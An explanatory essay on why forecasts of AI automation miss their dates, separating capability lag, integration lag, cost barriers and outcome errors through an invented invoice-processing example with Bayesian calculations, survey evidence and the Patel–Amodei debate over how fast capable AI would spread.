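# Capability lag and adoption lag: how to read an AI prediction that fails to come true on time

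## Why a predicted automation may not arrive on time

A *miss* is a dated prediction whose event had not happened by its date. A forecast of automation is a miss if people are still doing the work when the date passes. The miss alone does not show why. The machine may have made too many mistakes, or it may have worked well enough but firms were slow to adopt it or found that it cost more than their staff. The reason matters to anyone making the next forecast, because what to expect in the following years depends on whether the machine cannot do the job or can do it but sits unused.

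An invented prediction helps to distinguish the possible reasons for a delay: "by the end of 2026, AI agents will process half of all supplier invoices at mid-sized firms". To process an invoice, a clerk reads it, matches it to an order and a delivery, charges it to the right budget and sends it for payment. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task like this by acting through software, whereas a plain chatbot would only answer questions about it. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that the AI do this "with little to no human oversight".

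### Four ways for the invoice prediction to fail

Suppose that at the end of 2026, agents process only one invoice in ten. One explanation is that they make errors, such as paying a bill twice or charging a repair to the wrong budget, more often than finance directors will accept. This is a *capability lag*, a delay that occurs because no system can yet do the work reliably enough.

Automation may also be late because firms have not yet connected AI agents to their accounts, even though the agents do the work well in trials. The IT department may not have given the agents permission to post payments, the auditor may want to know who signs for them, and half the suppliers may appear in the records under two names. *Integration lag* is the time spent changing software, procedures, permissions, rules, training and organisation.

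Even when AI agents can process invoices and the necessary connections exist, firms may keep their clerks because an agent costs more per invoice. This *cost barrier* lasts as long as a capable system costs more than the work it replaces. Integration lag and the cost barrier together make up the *adoption lag*, the delay between when a system can do the work and when it is widely used.

In the last case, agents do process half of the invoices by the end of 2026, as predicted. But the forecaster also said that firms would dismiss their invoice clerks, and none has. This is an *outcome error*, a miss in which machines took over the task but the predicted consequence did not follow. One possible cause is that the job includes more than the task. The clerks also chase missing orders and argue with suppliers on the telephone, and they may now do more of that.

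A similar split appeared in a real forecast, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describing the years up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), his predictions about the technology "proved eerily accurate", while those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo disagrees with the guide about much else, but he conceded this point.

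Capability lag and adoption lag add up. Suppose a forecaster predicts that agents will process half of all invoices by the end of 2026, but agents only become reliable enough at the end of 2027 and only reach half of all invoices in the middle of 2030. The prediction is then three and a half years late, with twelve months of capability lag followed by thirty months of adoption lag. If adoption takes thirty months, agents had to be ready by the middle of 2024 to meet the original date, a requirement the forecaster may not have noticed. Even if agents had become ready at the end of 2026, the prediction would have come true two and a half years late.

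### What "able to do the work" means

The definition of capability lag depends heavily on reliability, which an average score measures poorly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four properties. Consistency means that the agent treats the same invoice the same way twice. Robustness means that it still works when a supplier moves the date to another corner of the page. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that a clerk knows which cases to check. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how bad the failures are, since paying a fraudster is much worse than entering the wrong budget code.

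Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every run is a coin toss. Suppose two agents each get 90 per cent of invoices right. One always fails on the same tenth, say the handwritten ones, and scores 1. The other has a 90 per cent chance of getting each invoice right and scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. A firm can send the handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the first agent, but it can't divide the work this way with the second, which might get any invoice wrong.

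Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and newer models need their own test. But accuracy and reliability are different whatever the newer models score, so a rising benchmark score alone is not enough to predict when capability lag will end in the invoice forecast.

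### From a method to reorganised work

Both lags are part of a longer process. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes that process for AI by adapting an older theory of how innovations spread. In the paper's terms, invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require firms, laws and habits to change. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into four stages and give a separate measure for each. The table applies these stages to the invoice case.

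| Stage | In the invoice case | Yardstick | Delay that arises here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A model learns to read documents and operate software | Benchmarks | Capability lag |
| Product | A vendor sells an invoice agent | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the AI | Capability lag, until the agent meets the firm's error limit |
| Early use | Some firms let agents post invoices, and clerks learn when to step in | Surveys | Adoption lag, from integration or cost |
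| Reorganised work | Firms rewrite their approval rules and redraw the clerks' jobs | Economic indicators | Adoption lag, mostly from integration |

Outcome error has no row, because it concerns what follows from the automation, for instance whether the redrawn jobs are fewer.

It is easy to mistake one stage for the next. A software company can switch on a new feature for every customer overnight, but diffusion may have hardly begun if few of them use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of users used these models, which work through a problem before answering, on any given day. If a vendor added an invoice agent to accounting software that half of all mid-sized firms already own, that alone would not fulfil the invoice prediction, because the firms might not use it.

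In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguishes the time it takes to do research, build hype, deploy at scale and reshape an economy. He argues that many predicted dates are wrong because people assume one of these stages will move at the pace of another. People disagree about how long each stage must last for AI, and about whether a capable enough system would shorten the later ones. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework only "unless and until" some break comes, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

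### "Can" questions and "does" questions

Depending on its wording, a forecast may be about feasibility, such as whether an agent can process a typical firm's invoices with no more errors than a clerk, or about use, such as whether agents process half of all invoices. The invented prediction is about use, so it can fail in 2026 even if agents have been able to match a clerk's accuracy since 2025.

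Asking forecasters about feasibility alone takes careful wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The broadest milestone, high-level machine intelligence, counted as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...", and the question included the instruction, in italics, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

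An invoice agent that works but costs more than a clerk could meet the wording for single tasks, which doesn't mention price. It would fail the other wording, which includes "more cheaply" and so makes cost part of what AI "can" do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey led by Grace, already had "better and more cheaply" in its definition. So a forecast that fails on cost alone may be a failed forecast of what AI "can" do under the survey's definition, but a case of adoption lag as this report uses the term.

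For one of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a website from scratch, with working payments, from a set of specifications and with no further human input. This forecast is about what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so it could be right even if human developers still build most such sites in 2029. A fair grader would give the specifications to the best available system and inspect the site. One good demonstration would confirm the forecast. If the system failed, the grader would still have to ask whether a leading laboratory could have built a better system within a year, had it wanted to, so a lack of demonstrations does not refute a forecast of this sort.

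People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a prediction came true because AI could do the task. A video posted in December 2026 of an agent handling a stack of invoices without a mistake would show that the invoice prediction had been possible, but not whether it had come true.

Survey respondents may confuse feasibility with adoption before anyone grades their predictions. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, again telling respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at all tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2116. This gap of nearly seventy years is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks, and a gap also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues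 do not know the cause. One of their suggestions is that some people answered the occupation question as though it required adoption, but the order of the questions or a different idea of physical work could also explain the gap. If specialists may have made this mistake despite the instruction, newspaper readers, who get no such instruction, will probably make it more often.

A question about what AI can do may also be too narrow to matter. Forecasters like events that anyone can check, such as exam results. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Passing all of these exams would not show that a system could process a week of invoices.

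### Why the causes are hard to separate

Capability lag ends and adoption lag begins on the day a system becomes able to do the work, but people disagree about when that day was. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect gave the tool the answer it was supposed to predict. Anyone who dated capability from the validation score would have counted a hospital's reluctance to use the tool as adoption lag, even though the tool did not work.

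Unreliability is also hard to classify, because a firm can pay to make up for some of it. If an agent gets one invoice in ten wrong, the firm can pay a clerk to check them all. The agent and the clerk together may then be accurate enough but too expensive, so the error rate that an engineer would call a capability lag is a cost barrier for the firm. The survey's definition requires the machine to work "unaided", so a machine that needs a checker does not yet qualify. The invoice prediction has no such requirement, and two graders could reasonably disagree about whether an invoice that an agent fills in and a clerk approves counts as one the agent has processed.

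The engineering around the model can also delay automation. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a *scaffold* as extra software that helps a model perform certain tasks, and *system integration* as combining a model with other software to make a system that is ready for use. System integration in this sense happens before there is a finished product, so it falls on the capability side, whereas integration lag, as defined above, begins after a capable system exists. A workable rule is to count connecting software as part of the product if a vendor writes it once for every customer, and as part of integration lag if each firm must do the work afresh.

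Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. Someone had to design those chains, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the design another bank could reuse. Lorica also finds that getting agents into production often depends on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software, though he warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

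Undocumented processes may be the hardest case to classify. Suppose everyone in an accounts department knows to charge one supplier's bills to the Leeds depot, whatever the invoice says, but nobody has written this down. An AI agent charges them to head office. One could attribute the error to unfinished integration work, since the firm never recorded the rule, or equally to the agent's inability to notice that something looks odd and ask a colleague, as any new clerk can.

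## How much a missed date should change a forecast

The date on which an automation arrives depends on three quantities:

*arrival date = the later of (date capable, date affordable) + integration time*

The date capable is when capability lag ends, and the date affordable is when running the system would cost no more than paying people. Suppose invoice agents become reliable enough at the end of 2027 and cheap enough in the middle of 2028, and integration then takes two years. They reach half of all invoices in the middle of 2030, as in the earlier example. The thirty months of adoption lag now consist of a six-month cost barrier and twenty-four months of integration lag. Only the later of the two dates affects the arrival, so making the agents reliable a year sooner, but no cheaper, would not bring it forward.

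The formula is a simplification, because firms can tidy their supplier records before any agent works, so part of the integration time may overlap with the wait for a capable system. Attitudes also affect integration time. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, mentions managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. Integration time varies a great deal by industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors.

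### What the miss shows by itself

If the deadline passes and agents process only one invoice in ten, the forecaster learns that the capability and adoption lags together ran past the deadline, but not which lag was longer than expected. Physicists have long had the same difficulty, because their predictions rest on a theory together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances. When a prediction fails, the physicist Pierre Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed". *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes the passage in full.

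A forecaster can use probability theory to estimate why a prediction missed its date. In an illustrative example, the forecaster starts by giving the invoice prediction a 70 per cent chance of coming true on time, a 15 per cent chance of a miss through capability lag, 10 per cent through integration lag and 5 per cent through a cost barrier. If the prediction then fails, the probabilities of the three causes must add up to 100 per cent. The forecaster therefore divides each by 0.30, the original chance of a miss, and gets 50 per cent for capability lag, 33 per cent for integration lag and 17 per cent for the cost barrier.

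Every cause is now more than three times as likely as before, but their proportions have not changed. Capability lag is still three times as likely as a cost barrier. The missed date alone is therefore no reason to become more convinced, relative to other explanations, that the technology is a dud or that managers are timid.

To shift the proportions, the forecaster needs an observation that is more likely under some causes than others. The forecaster could look at *low-friction adopters*, users with few barriers to adoption, such as an AI laboratory, a new firm or a lone freelancer. A firm founded last month has no old accounting system to connect and no committee that grants permissions. Suppose that these users do not use invoice agents either. If the agents are unreliable, the probability of this observation is high, say 0.9, though a few users might put up with the errors. If slow integration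 is holding everyone else back, the probability is low, say 0.2, because these users have little to integrate. If the agents are too expensive, the probability might be 0.7, since most low-friction adopters pay the same price as everyone else, although a laboratory that runs its own model may pay less.

The forecaster multiplies each of these by the probability after the miss:

- capability lag: 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45
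- integration lag: 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.07
- cost barrier: 0.17 × 0.7 = 0.12

The products add up to about 0.63. Dividing each by that total gives 71, 11 and 18 per cent. The last column of the table shows what the same calculation would have given if low-friction adopters had been using the agents.

| Illustrative example | Before the date | After the miss | Low-friction adopters do not use agents | Low-friction adopters use agents |
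|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival on time | 70% | – | – | – |
| Capability lag | 15% | 50% | 71% | 14% |
| Integration lag | 10% | 33% | 11% | 73% |
| Cost barrier | 5% | 17% | 18% | 14% |

This observation separates capability lag from integration lag well, because 0.9 is four and a half times 0.2. It does little to separate capability lag from a cost barrier, for which the figures are 0.9 and 0.7. Knowing whether firms use the agent when the vendor gives it away would help more with that second comparison.

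The result matters for other forecasts. Suppose a capability miss delays related capability forecasts, such as one about agents that check expense claims, by 12 months, and other misses don't delay them at all. After the miss alone, the expected delay is 0.50 × 12, or 6 months. After the news about low-friction adopters, it is 0.71 × 12, or about 8.5 months. The opposite news would have reduced it to under 2 months. A careful forecaster will already have included 1.8 months for the 15 per cent chance of a capability miss, and should add only the difference. The 8.5 months is an average, since under these assumptions the related forecast slips either by a year or not at all.

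A forecaster has to choose the likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.2, and one who chooses them after seeing the evidence can reach almost any answer. This supports the philosopher Deborah Mayo's objection that this kind of Bayesian reconstruction does not solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. She argues that scientists who do solve it test their auxiliary assumptions separately. For invoice agents, that could mean trying one at a firm whose records and permissions are already in order. The arithmetic is still useful for deciding which separate test to run. In a good test, the result is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, whoever chooses the likelihoods.

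### When more than one cause is at work

A *binding cause* of a miss is one whose removal would have let the prediction come true on time. Some misses have two. If agents were always cheap enough but became reliable only in June 2026, and integration takes a year, a prediction for the end of 2026 comes true six months late. It would have come true on time if agents had become reliable six months earlier or if integration took half as long. Other misses have no binding cause. If agents are neither reliable nor affordable until 2027, removing either obstacle alone still leaves the other.

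The terms of the formula can also affect each other. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that must decide when to commit to an AI system while the underlying models keep improving. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but not necessarily today's system if the firm cannot easily replace it later. Such a firm may be right to wait, particularly if a pilot would teach it little that would apply to the next model. Its delay looks like integration lag but is caused by fast progress in capability, nearly the opposite of what a disappointed observer would conclude. Counting deployments doesn't help much either, because a firm with a dozen disconnected pilots may be dithering or may be learning something useful, and one with a large deployment may have locked itself into a design that cannot work with better models.

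It is therefore sensible to include a "mixed" case from the start. In the illustrative example, the forecaster could move a fifth of the probability of each kind of miss into a separate category for misses in which the agents were late and the firms were also slow. The chances before the date are then 12 per cent for capability lag alone, 8 for integration lag alone, 4 for a cost barrier alone and 6 for the mixed case. After the miss they become 40, 27, 13 and 20 per cent. If the probability that low-friction adopters stay away is 0.8 in the mixed case, the same calculation as before gives 54, 8, 14 and 24 per cent.

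If a mixed miss delays related capability forecasts by 6 months, half as much as a pure capability miss, the expected delay falls slightly, from 8.5 months to about 8. But the mixed case, which the simpler version left out, now has a quarter of the probability. That would matter to someone deciding whether to spend money on better agents or on better records.

### What each cause implies for the next date

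A capability lag pushes back the forecast dates for later capabilities and for every use that depends on them. How many forecasts it affects depends on why the system failed. If invoice agents fail because they do not notice when something looks odd, forecasts about expense claims and insurance claims should move too. If they fail because they misread handwriting, most forecasts about software that handles typed documents can stay the same. One way to set the new dates is to stretch the old schedule to match the pace observed so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) does this for a scenario whose measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the expected speed.

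An integration lag is no reason to move capability dates. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) corrected a mistake of this kind in its estimate of how much of each industry's work AI could do. An earlier version updated that estimate using adoption rates from a US Census Bureau survey, which could have made it badly wrong for healthcare. New clinical models might greatly extend what AI can do in a hospital while adoption hardly moves, because the systems are waiting for clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The corrected version updates the estimate using the number of tasks that have become automatable instead of adoption data.

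Slow integration can also be followed by rapid catch-up. While a firm waits for its auditor to decide who signs for an agent's payments, agents keep improving, and once the auditor decides, the firm will install the current version rather than the one available when it first asked. The same ruling could free agents to handle invoices, expense claims and purchase orders, so several overdue predictions may come true almost together. A forecaster who had moved all three dates back by a year because of the first miss would then have moved them too far. Catch-up isn't certain, and its speed depends on the obstacle. One ruling can release thousands of firms at once, but if each firm has to clean up its own supplier list, they won't all be ready at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among experts over whether gaps in deployment will close quickly or persist.

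When cost is the barrier, the new date depends on how fast prices fall. If an agent costs *k* times as much per invoice as a clerk, and its price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will match the clerk after log *k* / log *r* years. An agent that costs four times as much and halves in price every year needs two years. If its price falls by only a fifth each year, it needs more than six. Firms then need time to integrate the agent, unless they have prepared in the meantime. A cost barrier is therefore the easiest cause to put a new date on, provided the forecaster uses the price of a system good enough for the job, not the price of the newest or cheapest model.

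After an outcome error the dates can stand, and what needs revision is the belief about what automation does to jobs.

### "Right but early"

A forecaster whose prediction failed can therefore reply that the technology was ready and only adoption was slow. This sounds reasonable and is sometimes true, but any forecaster can say it, whatever the facts.

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports studies in which experts on world politics made conditional forecasts about real events. He followed their reactions as events appeared to confirm or refute their forecasts. He wanted to know how often those who got it wrong resorted to what he calls belief-system defences, whether these defences preserved their confidence in their old views, and whether using them was rational. Overall, the experts tended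 to be overconfident and to hold on to their beliefs, especially those with a marked preference for simple explanations and settled answers.

According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters in trouble can always use the "off-on-timing" defence, the claim that the event will still happen eventually. Vague wording adds to the problem, since "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context.

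Tetlock studied political forecasters, and his results do not show that any particular AI forecaster is making excuses. He also leaves open whether the defences are rational. A case from astronomy, discussed in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982), shows why. Astronomers had observed that the moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in the calculation, after which the theory no longer matched observation. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that other influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter.

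Dorling argues that this was sound reasoning, though it looks like an excuse. He assumes that a scientist of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 90 per cent and the assumption about small influences 60 per cent, and that only about 2 per cent of the rival theories, weighted by how plausible they seemed, would have predicted the effect. On these numbers, Newton's theory falls only to 89.7 per cent, while the assumption falls to 0.3 per cent. Most of the lost probability comes from the assumption even if it starts out as the more probable of the two. Newton's theory loses so little because nearly all its rivals had also failed to predict the result.

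Dorling adds that social scientists can rarely count on such protection, because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicted the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall over the long run, when nearly every competing theory predicted they would rise. A forecaster of automation is in the same position as Marx, because many people thought AI would progress more slowly and expected the forecast to miss.

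Dorling's method can show how much a miss should lower confidence that capability is on schedule. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that capability is on schedule and 60 per cent sure that firms will adopt promptly, and assume for simplicity that the prediction comes true only if both hold. A miss then multiplies the odds that capability is on schedule by the forecaster's prior probability of slow adoption. Odds of 9 to 1 times 0.4 make 3.6 to 1, or 78 per cent. If the forecaster had instead been 90 per cent sure of prompt adoption, the odds would become 9 times 0.1, or 0.9 to 1, and confidence in the schedule would drop to 47 per cent. These inputs are again illustrative, but with other inputs too, a miss lowers confidence in the schedule less when the forecaster thought slow adoption more likely.

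"Adoption was slow" is therefore a legitimate reply if the forecaster said so beforehand. *AI 2027* predicted that the personal-assistant agents of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage", and the AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, judged this correct. Low use of these agents isn't evidence against the scenario, because the scenario predicted it. But besides integration problems, the scenario described agents as unreliable in practice and the better ones as expensive, so the low use it predicted doesn't show that capable agents were going unused.

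A forecaster who did not foresee slow adoption can still honestly blame it for a missed date by attaching a prediction that can fail. For example, rather than just saying that firms are slow, the forecaster could predict that among firms that let agents post payments by June 2027, most will use them for half of their invoices by the end of that year. If those firms still do not use the agents, permissions were not the obstacle.

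The reply also becomes less credible with each further miss. In the last column of the table, integration lag has a probability of 73 per cent. Suppose the forecaster now promises that firms will catch up within a year, and the chance of a second miss is 0.3 if integration was the cause and 0.8 if it was capability or cost. A second miss would then lower the probability of integration lag to 50 per cent. It may still be the best explanation, but the forecaster can no longer treat it as obvious.

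### Writing "can" and "does" forecasts in pairs

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by stating separately, before the predicted date, what they expect AI to be able to do and how much they expect people to use it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. One expert may predict artificial general intelligence by 2030 and another no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. Someone who holds both views needs to give two dates.

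For invoices, a set of linked forecasts might read as follows, again with illustrative probabilities:

- **Can:** By 31 December 2027, an agent on general sale will process 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from five mid-sized firms, with no more errors than the firms' own clerks and with nobody correcting it. Probability: 60 per cent.
- **Price:** By the same date, an agent that passes this test will cost less per invoice than a clerk. Probability if one passes: 70 per cent.
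- **Does:** By 31 December 2029, agents will process at least half of all supplier invoices at mid-sized firms, according to a survey named in advance. Probability: 40 per cent if an agent passes the test by its date, and 5 per cent if none does.

The overall chance of widespread use is then (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.05), or 26 per cent. A forecaster who thinks that figure is too low has to change one of the inputs, rather than raise the total because things seem to be moving fast.

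If an agent passes the test but firms do not use it, the capability forecast holds, and the forecaster can use the price forecast to help judge whether the adoption estimate failed because of cost or integration. If no agent passes and firms do not use them, the forecaster has learned little about how fast firms adopt, because the 40 per cent figure remains untested. Widespread use of agents that failed the test would be the most surprising result. It would suggest that the test was too strict, perhaps because firms tolerate more errors than their clerks' record implied, or have someone check the output.

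The "can" and "does" halves of a forecast need different evidence. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of worker evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, so it could help to settle a "can" forecast. It cannot settle a "does" forecast because, as the paper states, it measures neither adoption nor whether deployment would pay.

Some surveys already ask conditional questions of this kind. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot that described several hypothetical AI capability results and asked what acceleration and social effects would follow from each. The pilot involved only 8 specialists and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding forecasting record), so its design is more useful than its answers.

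A later and much larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic coauthors, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It collected the views of 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet put annual economic growth at 2.5 per cent, only half a point above the usual medium-run projections. Respondents also forecast the economy on the assumption of "rapid" progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If growth in 2030 is disappointing, a grader can first check whether that progress took place. If it did not, the forecasts that assumed it have not failed, because they have not yet been tested.

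## Would a truly capable AI spread at once?

Anyone who blames a missed date on slow adoption assumes that a capable AI can go largely unused for years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that cannot yet do most valuable work.

### The hiring argument

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately, and that an equally able AI could do the same. The argument has five steps:

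1. Firms take on skilled strangers all the time and soon get useful work from them.
2. An AI as able as such a person would be easier to take on. It could read the firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned there. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that had vetted one copy of an AI could simply run more.
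3. Firms would therefore adopt such an AI faster than they hire people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
4. They spend far less than that.
5. So no such AI exists yet.

Patel expects artificial general intelligence within a decade or two, and he thinks it would spread very fast. He defines it as the ability to automate about 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs completely.

### Learning on the job

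Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that a human assistant doesn't need specially built training for each small task. A person learns from a few corrections and applies them to the next case.

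Invoice clerks learn unwritten rules in the same way, for example that a certain supplier's bills are charged to the Leeds depot. A new clerk gets it wrong once, hears about it and remembers. An agent that cannot learn this way makes the same mistake every month until somebody writes the rule into its instructions, and an office may have hundreds of such rules.

Patel also argues that AI laboratories would not be paying for practice environments, in which models rehearse using a web browser or Excel, if models were about to learn such things by themselves. This is weaker evidence, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browser skills, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

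Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered Patel in their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said models already learn from their context window, the text they can take in at one time. A window of a million tokens, or word fragments, holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. A coding agent that reads a company's whole codebase may learn in minutes what takes a new engineer six months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one.

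A longer context window would help with the Leeds rule if the firm's records reveal it. Five years of invoices would show where the clerks charged that supplier's bills, and a good model could infer the rule from them. If the records don't show the rule, the agent has to ask someone and remember the answer. Amodei thinks present methods may be enough without human-like learning, and sees a good chance of achieving such learning within a year or two as well. Patel expects human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

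### How far revenue falls short

Patel writes that the laboratories' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off" what it would be if models matched knowledge workers. That is a factor of 10,000. In the interview he puts the world's wages at more than 50 trillion dollars a year, and a ten-thousandth of that is 5 billion. Anthropic alone exceeds that, since Amodei says its annual revenue grew from 1 billion to 9 or 10 billion dollars during 2025. If the leading laboratories together take in about 30 billion dollars, the world's wages are about 1,700 times their revenue, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

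Total wages are also a high estimate of potential AI revenue. The 50 trillion dollars includes manual work, and competition would probably push the price of AI labour well below a human wage. If AI did all of this work for a tenth of the pay, its revenue would be 5 trillion dollars, about 170 times the actual figure.

The gap is still large after this correction, and the fourth step of the argument still holds. But slow adoption of capable systems would also produce low revenue. To choose between the explanations, we need to know how much delay adoption can plausibly cause.

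### Two fast curves

Amodei told Patel that slow diffusion "is very real" and not only a result of the models' limitations. He describes one fast exponential curve for the models' capability and another, following it, for their spread through the economy. He expects them to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, and he does not expect that rate to last indefinitely.

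His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers can set it up very easily, and Anthropic does all it can to sell it to large companies. Yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt it many months before, say, a large food company. At the large company, it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Leaders who don't work closely with the technology have to decide it is worth 50 million dollars, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get access. Someone may also need to change permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release, and even though the AI could do the rewriting, a person has to ask for it.

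This is good evidence of integration lag, because the start-up and the food company can buy the same tool on the same day. A difference in the tool's ability can't explain the whole delay, though the tool may work less well on the food company's older software. Amodei is describing his own product and gives no measurements, but the obstacles he lists are ordinary.

The delay is too short, however, to explain the revenue gap, which is a factor of hundreds. Suppose large firms' spending grows tenfold a year, like that of start-ups, but runs six months behind. Spending grows by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) in six months, so large firms would spend about a third of what they would have spent without the delay.

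Amodei does not need slow adoption to explain the rest, because he agrees that the models of February 2026 fell short. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he told Patel. He said, for example, that models had to become more reliable at operating a computer through its screen. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark for this skill, had risen from roughly 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months. He and Patel therefore largely agree about why AI had not replaced office workers by then, but they disagree about how much delay will remain once AI can replace them.

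Programmers' experience supports Patel on one point. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that programming had changed greatly in those two months. If that is right, many programmers had been held back by the agents' limited capability, and they changed how they worked almost as soon as the agents improved. But programmers who choose their own tools face few obstacles to adopting new ones, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly a bank would adopt them.

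### Buying computing power a year too early

A company that sells AI risks its own money on a forecast of adoption, because data centres take a year or two to build and it must order computing power long before it knows how many customers will pay for it. Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy far more computing power, given that Amodei had a hunch that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two.

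Amodei answered with a simplified calculation. Anthropic's revenue was running at about 10 billion dollars a year at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold, it would reach 100 billion at the end of that year and 1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this curve could order a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year from then on, a commitment of 5 trillion over five years. If revenue came to only 800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Slower growth or a delay would leave it much further short:

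| Growth from 10 billion dollars at the start of 2026 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the trillion-dollar bill covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold each year, after a year's delay | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei is more confident about the technology than about how soon it will earn revenue. Once the AI "geniuses" exist, he thinks it could take one or two years, or at a stretch five, for revenue to reach trillions. Even an AI-invented cure would have to go through trials, manufacture and approval, and he recalls that the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

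Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan did not want them, they could start their own company, or the lab could have them do AI research. This is the strongest version of the hiring argument, because it does not depend on an employer's willingness to hire. Amodei replied that returns diminish, so $1 trillion of computing may not achieve much more than $300 billion would, and the larger order risks financial ruin.

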